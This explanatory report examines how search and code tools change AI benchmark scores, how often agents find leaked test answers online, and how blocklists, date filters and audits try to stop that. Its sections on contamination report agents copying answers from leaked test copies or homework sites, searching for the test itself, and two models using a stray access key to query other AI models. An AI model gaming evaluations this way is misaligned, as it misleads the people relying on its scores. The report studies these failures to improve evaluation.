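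Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already have strong internal knowledge and modestly helps those with gaps. Gemini 3 Pro fits this explanation well, but the other models fit it less well. Search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate, even though Sonnet was not a strong estimator without it. In the main experiment, which had more questions and no search, Sonnet's median error was 80% at the same low reasoning setting, slightly worse than GPT-5.2's 71%. Gemini 3 Flash was much more accurate than either of them, and search did not clearly harm its performance.

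Another possible explanation is the choice of questions. The exact statistic isn't published, so a search is likely to return a similar one, perhaps for a different year or age group, or with a different cut-off for "extremely high". A model that had a reasonable guess may then replace it with the wrong statistic. If this is right, the risk is greatest on questions made search-resistant by asking for a derived figure, because the web has plenty of numbers that look right.

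### What code adds

Running code is a different kind of help from searching, and it works on different questions. Take a well-known puzzle: in how many ways can you make 100 cents from coins of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 cents? The answer, 292, appears in many textbooks and on many web pages, so a search will find it. Change the amount to 137 cents and a search may well fail, because few people have had a reason to publish that number. A short program finds it at once:

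```
ways = [1] + [0] * 137
for coin in (1, 5, 10, 25, 50):
    for amount in range(coin, 138):
        ways[amount] += ways[amount - coin]
print(ways[137])
```

The program keeps a list of the number of ways to make each amount from 0 to 137 cents. It starts with one way to make 0 cents, using no coins, and no way to make any other amount. It then introduces one type of coin at a time. For each amount, it adds to its entry the number of ways to make what is left after using one of those coins. After the 1-cent coin, every entry is 1. After the 5-cent coin, the entry for 10 cents is 3, because 10 cents can include zero, one or two 5-cent coins. After the 50-cent coin, the entry for 137 cents is 704.

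Besides counting cases and calculating, a program can check a derivation. The coin program can also print the entry for 100 cents, and a result of 292 would confirm that the method is sound.

Running code can catch errors that look convincing on paper. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling again would give 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31. A model that has wrongly inferred the doubling rule can discover its mistake by running a program that counts the regions for six points.

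A strong model can often do such work without a sandbox by writing out the steps, such as the page of arithmetic it takes to get to 704. Code then mainly makes the answer faster and more reliable, and the gain in score may be small. On ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with short final answers, Anthropic reports 91.33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without tools and 93.88% with them. The model tried each of the 49 problems four times, so its score rose slightly, from 179 to 184 right answers out of 196. Anthropic doesn't specify which tools the model had.

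Code has produced much larger gains on questions about images. On several of these tests, Anthropic gave its models a sandbox with image-analysis software and a tool for cropping pictures, but no web search. FigQA and CharXiv consist of questions about figures in scientific papers, ScreenSpot-Pro requires a model to locate small buttons and menus in screenshots, and Chartography covers specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps.

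| Test | Model | Without tools | With code and cropping | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv Reasoning | Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | 93.2% | 7.1 |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% | 17.4 |
| FigQA | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% | 9.3 |
| FigQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.5% | 75.1% | 16.6 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% | 13.3 |
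| ScreenSpot-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 83.1% | 25.4 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |

Fable 5.1 gained more than ten times as much on Chartography as it gained from search and code together on Humanity's Last Exam. Code can help a model read a chart by measuring positions in pixels. Suppose the vertical axis has its 0 at pixel row 400 and its 100 at row 100, and a program finds the curve at row 235. The value is then (400 − 235) ÷ (400 − 100) × 100, which is 55. A model without tools has to judge the height by eye. The model needs no new facts in either case, so a gain of this kind doesn't measure stored knowledge.

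The weaker model gained more in each of these pairs, which again narrowed the gap. On Chartography, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13.0 points without tools and by 3.2 with them. Newer models without tools are also catching up to older models with them, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. In November, Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at 73.4% on Chartography without tools, most of the way to the score its predecessor needed code to reach.

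BenchCAD is a test where tools let a model check its work. The model sees pictures of a machine part and has to write a program that produces the same shape. The score measures how much the two solids overlap, with 1 for a perfect match. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. Much of the gain is presumably because the model can run its draft in a sandbox, compare the result with the pictures and correct it before answering.

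On PRBench, in contrast, code barely changed scores. Akyürek and colleagues gave three of the models they tested a code interpreter as well as search. Compared with search alone, the largest change was a drop of 0.008, from 0.333 to 0.325, for Grok 4 Fast in finance. A question about how to structure a company purchase depends much more on judgement than on arithmetic that a model can't do without code.

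GPT-6 Astra solved three fewer of Chandra and colleagues' 50 research-level physics problems without internet access than with it. This is the clearest figure for the effect of search or code alone on research-level physics. Anthropic's results on CritPt, a set of 71 theoretical physics problems, are all with tools, so they can't be used to measure how much the tools added.

On Humanity's Last Exam, too, the runs with tools turn on search and code together, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed to Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain. The exam's reviewers were supposed to mark down questions that were hard only for lack of a calculator or a program, so code should matter less there than search.

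To separate the effects of search and code, an evaluator would need four runs: without tools, with code only, with search only, and with both. Suppose the scores were 50%, 54%, 56% and 58%. Code would then add 4 points without search, but only 2 points with it. The gains overlap because a model can answer some questions with either tool. For instance, it can find a physical quantity in a published table or calculate it from an equation it remembers. PRBench has all of these runs except the one with code only. If the evaluator had only the runs without tools and with both, as on Humanity's Last Exam, they would see the 8-point gain but could not tell that code alone would have added 4 points and search alone 6.

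## How often do agents find the test's own answers online?

In mid-2025, three web-searching agents came across copies of Humanity's Last Exam while answering about 3.4% of its questions, which raised their scores by roughly half a point. Agents find answers far more often on some older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, another agent opened pages that gave the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

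Researchers use the term search-time contamination for cases where a model searches the web during a test and finds material derived from that test, sometimes with the answers. Ordinary data contamination happens earlier, when test questions end up in a model's training data. An agent can find a test without looking for it, because when it searches for a distinctive phrase from a question, the best match may be a copy of that question. Search-resistant questions may be more prone to this, because few ordinary pages match their wording.

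The copies come from many places. Researchers publish test sets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and other people download and repost them. Papers and blog posts print sample questions, and homework and exam-preparation sites collect many kinds of questions.

### Three agents and one website

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) first measured this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They work at Scale AI, which co-organised Humanity's Last Exam. In May and June 2025 they ran three agents from the search company Perplexity (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on the exam, on GPQA, and on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They chose Perplexity because its software let them block sites, limit searches to certain sites and filter pages by date.

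Their detector looked only at web addresses. It flagged a question if the agent had retrieved any page whose address contained "huggingface" and a name for the test, such as "gpqa" or "hle". These are the shares it flagged:

| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA (four runs per question) | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

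The detector misses copies on other sites and copies under another name. It can also raise false alarms, because it doesn't check whether the page shows the question being asked and because the letters "hle" also occur in "athlete". The missed copies are probably the bigger problem.

The rates also depend as much on Perplexity's search system as on the tests. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect those companies' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

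On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents scored much higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and about 20 for Sonar Deep Research. In one log, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a reposted copy of the exam, and submitted that one instead. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every flagged question right. But they did so well on the others that the gap was only about 7 points, which could have been due to chance. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions, and sometimes did slightly worse.

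These gaps are between different sets of questions, and the flagged ones could have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the flagged questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. This is much better evidence because both runs used the same questions. They had also picked the questions by which pages the agent saw, not by whether it answered correctly, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to fall just because the first run was lucky. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that had not appeared in the first comparison.

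The effect on the total score is the share of questions with a leak, multiplied by how much the leak raises accuracy on those questions:

inflation = *e* × (*a* − *b*)

where *e* is the share of questions exposed, *a* is the accuracy on them with the leak, and *b* is the accuracy on the same questions without it. For Humanity's Last Exam this gives 0.034 × 15, or about 0.5 points, which is some 13 of the 2,500 questions. The 15 points are uncertain, because each agent had only 80 to 86 flagged questions, but even a 25-point drop would add up to less than one point of total score.

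Half a point can still change a ranking, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos Preview were only 0.3 points apart on this exam with tools. But half a point is small compared with what these agents gained from searching.

### Five search settings

To see where that gain came from, Han and colleagues ran all three tests under five settings:

| Setting | What the agent could search | Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA |
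|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | Highest scores |
| No search | Nothing | Far lower scores |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything else | Slightly below default |
| Only Hugging Face | That one site | Well below the date cutoff |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the test's release | Below default, well above no search |

Search helped Sonar Deep Research the most, roughly tripling its score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubling its score on SimpleQA. If a score rose from 5% to 15%, for example, the copies on Hugging Face would account for about half a point of the 10-point gain.

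The remaining gain could include leaks from elsewhere. Even with Hugging Face blocked, an agent could find the same question in a paper, on a blog or on a site that copies other sites, and the detector would not flag it. Han and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened.

The date cutoff excludes copies of the released test, though a contributor may have taken a question from an older page. Scores with the cutoff were still well above those with no search, so a good part of the gain from search probably came from ordinary research material.

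The drop from the default setting to the date cutoff is harder to interpret. Newer pages clearly helped, especially for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, and some of them may have been copies or discussions of the test. But Perplexity's filter uses the dates in its own index, and when a date is missing or wrong, it can let through a new page or hide an old one. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing useful old pages.

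GPQA scores barely changed in any of the five settings. Han and colleagues conclude that the models can answer most GPQA questions without looking anything up. Leaked answers can add little to such a score, even if an agent often finds them.

### Three grades of leak

A suspicious address doesn't prove that the agent saw an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three grades of leak and use a different detector for each:

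1. **Benchmark metadata leakage.** The search returns an address that suggests test material. The detector matches addresses against a list of patterns, which includes dataset names, Hugging Face, GitHub and exam-preparation sites.
2. **Question-context leakage.** A page the agent opens contains the question's wording, or the passage the question came from, but no answer. The detector finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and divides it by the length of the question.
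3. **Explicit answer leakage.** The page contains both the question and its answer. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and flags it only if it has long verbatim stretches of the question with the correct answer attached.

The third detector was checked by hand. On part of one question set, it caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms, though that sample contained at most a dozen leaks. On another set, about 95% of its flags were correct. The detector matches only verbatim text, so it misses paraphrased or translated copies.

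The main experiment used Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent whose searches and page visits are fully visible. It answered six sets of medical questions with and without web search. For MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, Wang and colleagues left out the shorter half of the questions, which are more likely to need only recall.

| Question set | Questions | Answer exposed | Score without search | Score with search |
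|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA dates from 2022 and takes its questions from real entrance exams, which many study sites reprint. MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025, so copies of their questions had less time to spread.

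The share of exposed questions also limits how much leaks can have raised the score, since each leaked answer can help on only one question. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by about 12 points but exposed fewer than 1% of the answers. Even if the detector missed some leaks, nearly all of that gain must have come from something else.

On MedMCQA, the leaks could matter much more. The agent got 94.9% of the exposed questions right and 84.7% of the others. If it would have scored 84.7% on the exposed questions without the leaks, the leaks added 0.243 × (94.9 − 84.7), or about 2.5 points. If it would have scored only 72.5% on them, its overall score without search, the leaks added 0.243 × (94.9 − 72.5), or about 5.4 points. On these estimates, leaked answers explain between a sixth and a little over a third of the gain from searching. Both estimates assume that the exposed questions are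 about as hard as the rest, which nobody has tested.

### Where the 4% comes from

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on the biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The three exposed answers can't account for that figure, because three of 149 questions are worth only 2.0 percentage points.

The figure appears to come from a comparison based on web addresses. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared, a difference of 4.05 points. This comparison treats the other 72 questions as contaminated, although for 66 of them the agent saw only an address that matched one of the patterns. The patterns are very broad and include the words "question" and "test", so a page about a blood test could match.

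The samples are also small. The agent answered 16 of the 77 unflagged questions correctly and 21 of the 72 flagged ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the same comparison on MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on questions with no suspicious address and 87.3% on the whole set, which would absurdly imply that contamination lowered its score by about 3 points. MedQA shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. This is probably because agents search for longer on hard questions, and each extra search is another chance to see a suspicious address, so flagged questions are often harder than the others.

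Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume equal difficulty. They also note that a suspicious web address alone didn't reliably help the agent, and they found a clear effect only when it saw the answer itself. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time in the step where the leak occurred, and its answer in the next step was correct 79% of the time. On MedQA, the share of correct answers rose from 8% to 90%.

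Those jumps overstate the benefit, because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong and the agent might have reached the right answer later anyway. But they do show that the agent used what it found. In one case it opened a page on Chegg, a homework site, dropped its own reasoning and took the answer from the page. Some sites list the options in a different order, which sometimes misled the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself.

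### Seeing an answer without needing it

An agent may see a leaked answer to a question it would have got right anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research, which visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, a gain of 2 points out of a possible 3.

Leaks do more damage on tests where models score low, such as Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, because a leaked copy is much more likely to supply an answer that the model couldn't have produced itself.

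Anthropic had to deal with this difference when it corrected a BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6. In a set-up where several copies of the model worked together, a better detector found 11 answers that had come from leaked material. Anthropic blocked the pages involved and ran those questions again, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had simply marked all 11 answers wrong, it would have fallen to about 85.9%, so most of that drop would have penalised the model for questions it could answer without the leak. (Some of the eight may have been lucky, or may have relied on a leak that nobody had found.)

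Most of these leaks came from papers and blog posts. But *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that on two of the 1,266 questions, the model recognised the test and obtained its answers.

### Possible leaks and proven ones

An agent may have a route to a test's answers online without ever using it. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine combinations of test and agent from a public leaderboard. They considered the route open if the agent could retrieve pages, the prompt contained something it could look up, and there was evidence that nothing blocked access. The route was open in seven cases and partly open in the other two, but they couldn't establish that the agent had used it in any of the nine. In most cases, the surviving records didn't contain enough information to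 tell.

They also searched the web themselves for solutions to 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. Of 40 searches, 7 led directly to the official solution and 23 led part of the way there.

The leaderboard does have confirmed cases for other agents. Its repair record lists 29 visits to copies of GAIA, a test for general assistants, by an agent whose GAIA runs Yang and colleagues didn't audit. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), who built the leaderboard, used language models to help read the logs of 21,730 runs. They found agents that searched Hugging Face for the test instead of solving the task.

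The lowest rate comes from a test of Japanese financial knowledge. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) gave 12 models a terminal and web access and tested them on 321 questions from certification exams held between May and August 2026. The official answers were already public, so the agents were told not to consult them. A language model checked the log of every attempt. In 8 of 11,556 attempts (0.07%), a search preview showed an answer and the agent's final answer matched it. None of the eight agents had searched for an answer key, and several had told the search engine to exclude pages with answers.

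This count is probably a little low, because the auditing model saw only the beginning and end of each long page, and a preview counted only if the agent's answer matched it. But the true rate would have to be far higher to explain how much the models gained from their tools. The score of GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, rose from 57.7% to 87.6% with tools, yet the audit found a leaked answer in only 3 of its 963 attempts. The models mostly looked up the relevant laws in the government's database.

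### How the defences work and where they fail

One defence is a canary string, a unique run of characters that test makers put in a dataset so that AI developers can find the dataset and keep it out of their training data. The string doesn't stop a search engine from showing a page that contains it. An evaluator could program a scaffold to block any such page, but this would catch only copies that still contain the string. Han and colleagues found reposted copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA from which someone had removed it.

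Both tests are gated on Hugging Face, which means people must request access to the files. This keeps search tools away from the official version. But anyone with access can repost the questions without the gate, and such copies caused the leaks that Han and colleagues detected. They asked for a number of these copies to be removed or gated, so a repeat of their experiment might find fewer, at least until someone posts new ones. Publishing an agent's logs can also spread the questions. Han and colleagues warn about this, but they released their own logs in full so that others could check the results.

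Blocklists stop an agent from opening certain pages during its search. The crudest block a single site, as *MiroThinker* (2025), an open research agent, did with Hugging Face during its tests. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked any page whose address contained one of 27 patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI and several homework sites, while others cover a single article or forum thread that discusses the exam.

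One of the patterns is "last-exam", which blocks a blog post with those words in its address. The same post under another title would get through. A blocklist can only contain addresses that someone has already found or guessed, so it tends to miss new copies. It also blocks pages that don't contain the answers. With all of Hugging Face blocked, a model can't read the machine-learning software documentation there, even if it needs that documentation to solve a question without looking up the answer.

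A blocklist also has to cover every route to the web. Anthropic applied its list to both the search tool and the tool that opens pages, because a search preview alone can give away an answer, as it did in all eight Japanese cases. A sandbox with internet access may offer another route, since a program can download a page that the search tool would block. In an early trial, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left an access key in the agents' working environment, and two models used it to send requests to other AI models. One of them asked a Perplexity model, which had its own web search, where a question had come from. The instructions didn't forbid this at the time, and a blocklist on the agent's own search tool would not have applied to the Perplexity model's search.

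If publication dates are reliable, date filters can exclude everything published after a test's release, including copies nobody has noticed. Their main drawback is that they also hide legitimate new research. They can't be used for questions about recent events, and they don't help if a question's author copied it from an older page.

A transcript audit is a check for leaks after the run. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript from Humanity's Last Exam, and staff reviewed the ones it flagged. They marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that it came from a page about the exam. Audits can catch copies that no blocklist covered, but they also miss some, as Anthropic's corrections to Opus 4.6's scores show. Outsiders can audit an agent only if they can see what it read, and many commercial agents show just a summary and a list of links.

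Each of these methods misses something different, so Han and colleagues recommend using several at once. Anthropic's combination of a blocklist and an audit is a reasonable example, and its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 again includes a blocklist for the exam.

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter solution, in which every agent searches the same closed collection of documents instead of the live web. This works only if the collection doesn't contain the source of the questions. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, showed no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tested Valyu on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks on most of them (65 of 100 in their appendix, 78% in the main text).

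It is debatable whether all of these are contamination. Han and colleagues' definition covers material derived from the test, but a PubMed abstract is a source used to write the test. An agent that finds the original study has done what a good researcher would do. But if the question was meant to test whether the model could reason its way to the result, finding the abstract defeats that purpose as much as finding the answer key would.

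## Do browsing agents discover answers or confirm what they already know?

Browsing agents do both. In tests published in May 2026, models without tools solved between a fifth and nearly half of BrowseComp when given four attempts per question. But agents also find many answers they can't produce from memory. On a later version of the test, GPT-4.1 answered about 4% of the questions without search and 35% with a good search engine.

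The final score can't separate the two, because grading checks only the answer.

### Questions written backwards from the answer

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), people wrote each question by first choosing an object, such as a person or a place, and then picking several properties that together fit nothing else. The answer to one question is a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

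This method makes answers hard to find and easy to verify. Someone with no candidate in mind may have to search the casts of hundreds of programmes, but someone who already suspects a particular series can check three biographies in a few minutes. A model that already knows a lot about 1990s television therefore has an advantage.

The writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research failed to answer their questions. When Allabadi and colleagues gave 60 of the questions to three agents in 2025, the agents solved none. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved most of the full set.

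### Answering with the tools removed

*LiveBrowseComp*, by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, contains three experiments on how much of this success comes from searching. In one, the researchers removed every tool and let six models try each question four times. The score, pass@4, is the share of questions a model solved at least once.

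MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With tools, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek gained 49.4, so they finished close together, at 73.0% and 69.8%. If neither model lost any questions by searching, MiniMax could have solved 61% of its total without tools, and DeepSeek only 29%. (DeepSeek's closed-book run also had extended reasoning turned off, so tools may not explain its whole gain.)

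Pass@4 overstates how reliable stored knowledge is. If MiniMax solved each of those questions in only one of its four attempts, its average score would be 11%. Some of the successes are probably lucky guesses from a short list of candidates. But a short list is very useful to an agent that can check each candidate in a browser before answering.

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 5.8 points for MiniMax, 8.0 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6, which is in the same range as the gains for Anthropic's models. Such small gains are weak evidence that agents only confirm what they already know, because they can also mean that searching doesn't help, as on many of the exam's mathematics questions.

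Closed-book success may also come from leaked answers in the training data. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that found a public GitHub page correcting the spelling of a BrowseComp answer. The same page could end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, after answering one school mathematics problem from GSM8K, went on to reproduce the next test questions with their worked solutions.

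For BrowseComp, the evidence is circumstantial. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without search on 830 BrowseComp questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 19.5% and GPT-5 scored 26.2%, while the other eight scored no higher than 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that o3 and GPT-5 may have trained on BrowseComp. The two models may also simply know more, or be better at testing candidate answers against the clues.

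A fair test would use new, unpublished questions about equally old facts. A model with broad knowledge should do about as well on these as on published ones, while a model that had memorised answers should do much worse. Every model scored below 2% without tools on the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, but those questions also rely on new facts, so the scores can't show whether models had memorised the older answers.

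### One library, several search engines

On the open web, pages appear and disappear, and search companies don't publish how they rank results. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents. They could then change the search engine while keeping the model, questions and documents the same.

To build its library, BrowseComp-Plus gave o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones. Each of the remaining 830 questions has about six supporting documents, about three of which contain the answer.

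To make searching difficult, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran those on Google, and added the results to the library. Each question ended up with about 76 "hard negatives", pages that match part of the question but don't answer it.

They compared several search engines. The weakest, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The strongest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, uses a neural network to turn texts into lists of numbers, so it can match passages with similar meanings but different wording. When Chen and colleagues entered the full questions as queries, the top five results contained 1.2% of the supporting documents with BM25 and 14.5% with Qwen3. These are the agents' scores:

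| Model | No search | Weak search engine (BM25) | Strong search engine (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

A model has the same stored knowledge in all three columns, so most of the differences within a row must come from what it retrieved. GPT-4.1 answered 32 of the 830 questions without search and 294 with the strong search engine. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 14 to 305. These models can't have been mainly confirming answers they already knew well enough to give when asked directly.

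Finding the supporting documents was much harder for GPT-4.1 than using them. It scored 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it all the documents for each question.

The library is easier to search than the web, because Chen and colleagues chose both the evidence and the distractors for these questions. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, have since moved the questions to a collection of 553 million documents to make the search more realistic.

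### Searching with the evidence removed

The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers used the same library for a harsher experiment. They removed every document that supported a correct answer and left the search tool running. All six models did worse than they had with no tools:

| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search with the evidence removed (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
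| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers call the problem "intrinsic knowledge dependence". In their view, agents guess from memory, search for confirmation, and go wrong when they don't find any. They argue that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches turn up nothing useful.

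But giving up a guess can be reasonable when an agent finds no support for it. Suppose an agent makes 100 guesses, of which 25 are right. In a normal library, it finds support for 20 of the right guesses and 5 of the wrong ones. Of the 75 guesses without support, only 5 are right, so an agent used to such a library should treat an unsupported guess as very probably wrong. If someone then removes the evidence, all 25 right guesses lack support, and the agent can't tell that the library has changed.

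The agent would still lose nothing by submitting its guess, since wrong answers carry no penalty. But the hard negatives were still in the library, so the agent's searches kept returning pages that fitted some of the clues and pointed to other answers.

The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt included "make your best educated guess", while the default search prompt included "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that follows the search prompt may withhold a correct answer it can't support, and the published scores don't separate missing answers from wrong ones. This difference probably explains at most part of the drop, because the Kimi models had a different search prompt and their scores fell even more steeply.

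Two more runs would help separate these causes. One would replace the hard negatives with unrelated pages, and the other would include the instruction to guess in the search prompt.

These agents often abandoned correct answers after poor search results, whereas an agent that only tried to confirm its first idea would have kept it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro similarly became less accurate with search in Hobor and colleagues' experiment. The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% is better evidence that agents handle unhelpful results badly than that they trust their memory too much.

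### Where the queries come from

In their third experiment, the *LiveBrowseComp* researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. They called a query "model-originated" if the information came up first in the model's own reasoning, and "retrieval-originated" if it came up first in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. (The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* puts the late share at 70–80%, based on the study's chart.)

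A model-originated query can still depend heavily on what the agent has read. For example, an agent working on the earlier question about the lighthouse keeper's daughter whose town's cannery burned down might read about a cannery fire near the mouth of the Columbia River, then search for Astoria, a town there that the page doesn't mention. The name comes from the model's memory, but the page prompted it. *AgentIR* (2026) likewise notes that agents' hypotheses draw on both stored knowledge and everything they have retrieved so far.

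Two labels are also rather few. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) traces each word of a query to the user's question, an earlier query, a retrieved document or none of these. It treats only the last group as coming from the model's memory, so a query that merely rearranges the question's clues isn't counted as a guess.

Documents may play a somewhat larger part in everyday use. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in documents from the same session. But most of these sessions were simple fact-finding, and a word can match by coincidence.

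*LiveBrowseComp* also measures how often agents used supporting evidence after finding it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. Across the four models reported, the rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

Chen and colleagues found much higher rates using a different measure. With the strong search engine, GPT-5 cited 77% of the supporting documents it had retrieved, and GPT-4.1 cited 61%. Their prompt asked for citations, and they counted a cited document however long ago the model had retrieved it. Under the three-round rule, an agent that reads a page in round 5 but doesn't need it until round 12 would count as ignoring it.

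Both measures can also miss indirect help. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) points out that a document that doesn't answer the question can supply the term that makes the next query work.

### Guessing and checking

Starting from a guess is often a good way to search, as it was for the laboratory worker who suspected that the wrong collection tube had been used. *OpenResearcher* (2026) likewise describes people doing research as looking for passages relevant to "a working hypothesis", though this is a general description, not a finding about experts.

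Success depends on whether the agent drops a guess that doesn't fit. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compares six agents on the 830 questions, using the same library, search engine and scaffold. The answer to one question is the state bird of Idaho, and the clues describe the state's capital, population growth, governor and border. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 made almost the same number of searches on this question. Kimi K2.6 tested the clues against one state after another and reached the correct answer, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread the clue about the border, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

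The Idaho question falls between discovery and confirmation. Kimi needed the documents to tell which state was right, but it could already list every possible answer. A closed-book test could still count this as a failure of knowledge.

Liu and Zhu also looked at 366 questions for which some agents had retrieved a page containing the answer and others had not. Agents that retrieved such a page were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. So while searching, agents almost never answered these questions correctly from memory alone. The 2.2% is consistent with the low scores in the library without evidence, where no agent could retrieve such a page.

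This still doesn't show that the agents discovered the answers. An agent that guesses correctly will usually search for its guess and retrieve the page that confirms it, which puts it in the 73.8% group. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't separate skillfully written queries from queries that draw on prior knowledge. Neither they nor *LiveBrowseComp* reports how often the correct answer appears in an agent's reasoning before the agent has retrieved a page containing it, which would be a more direct measure.

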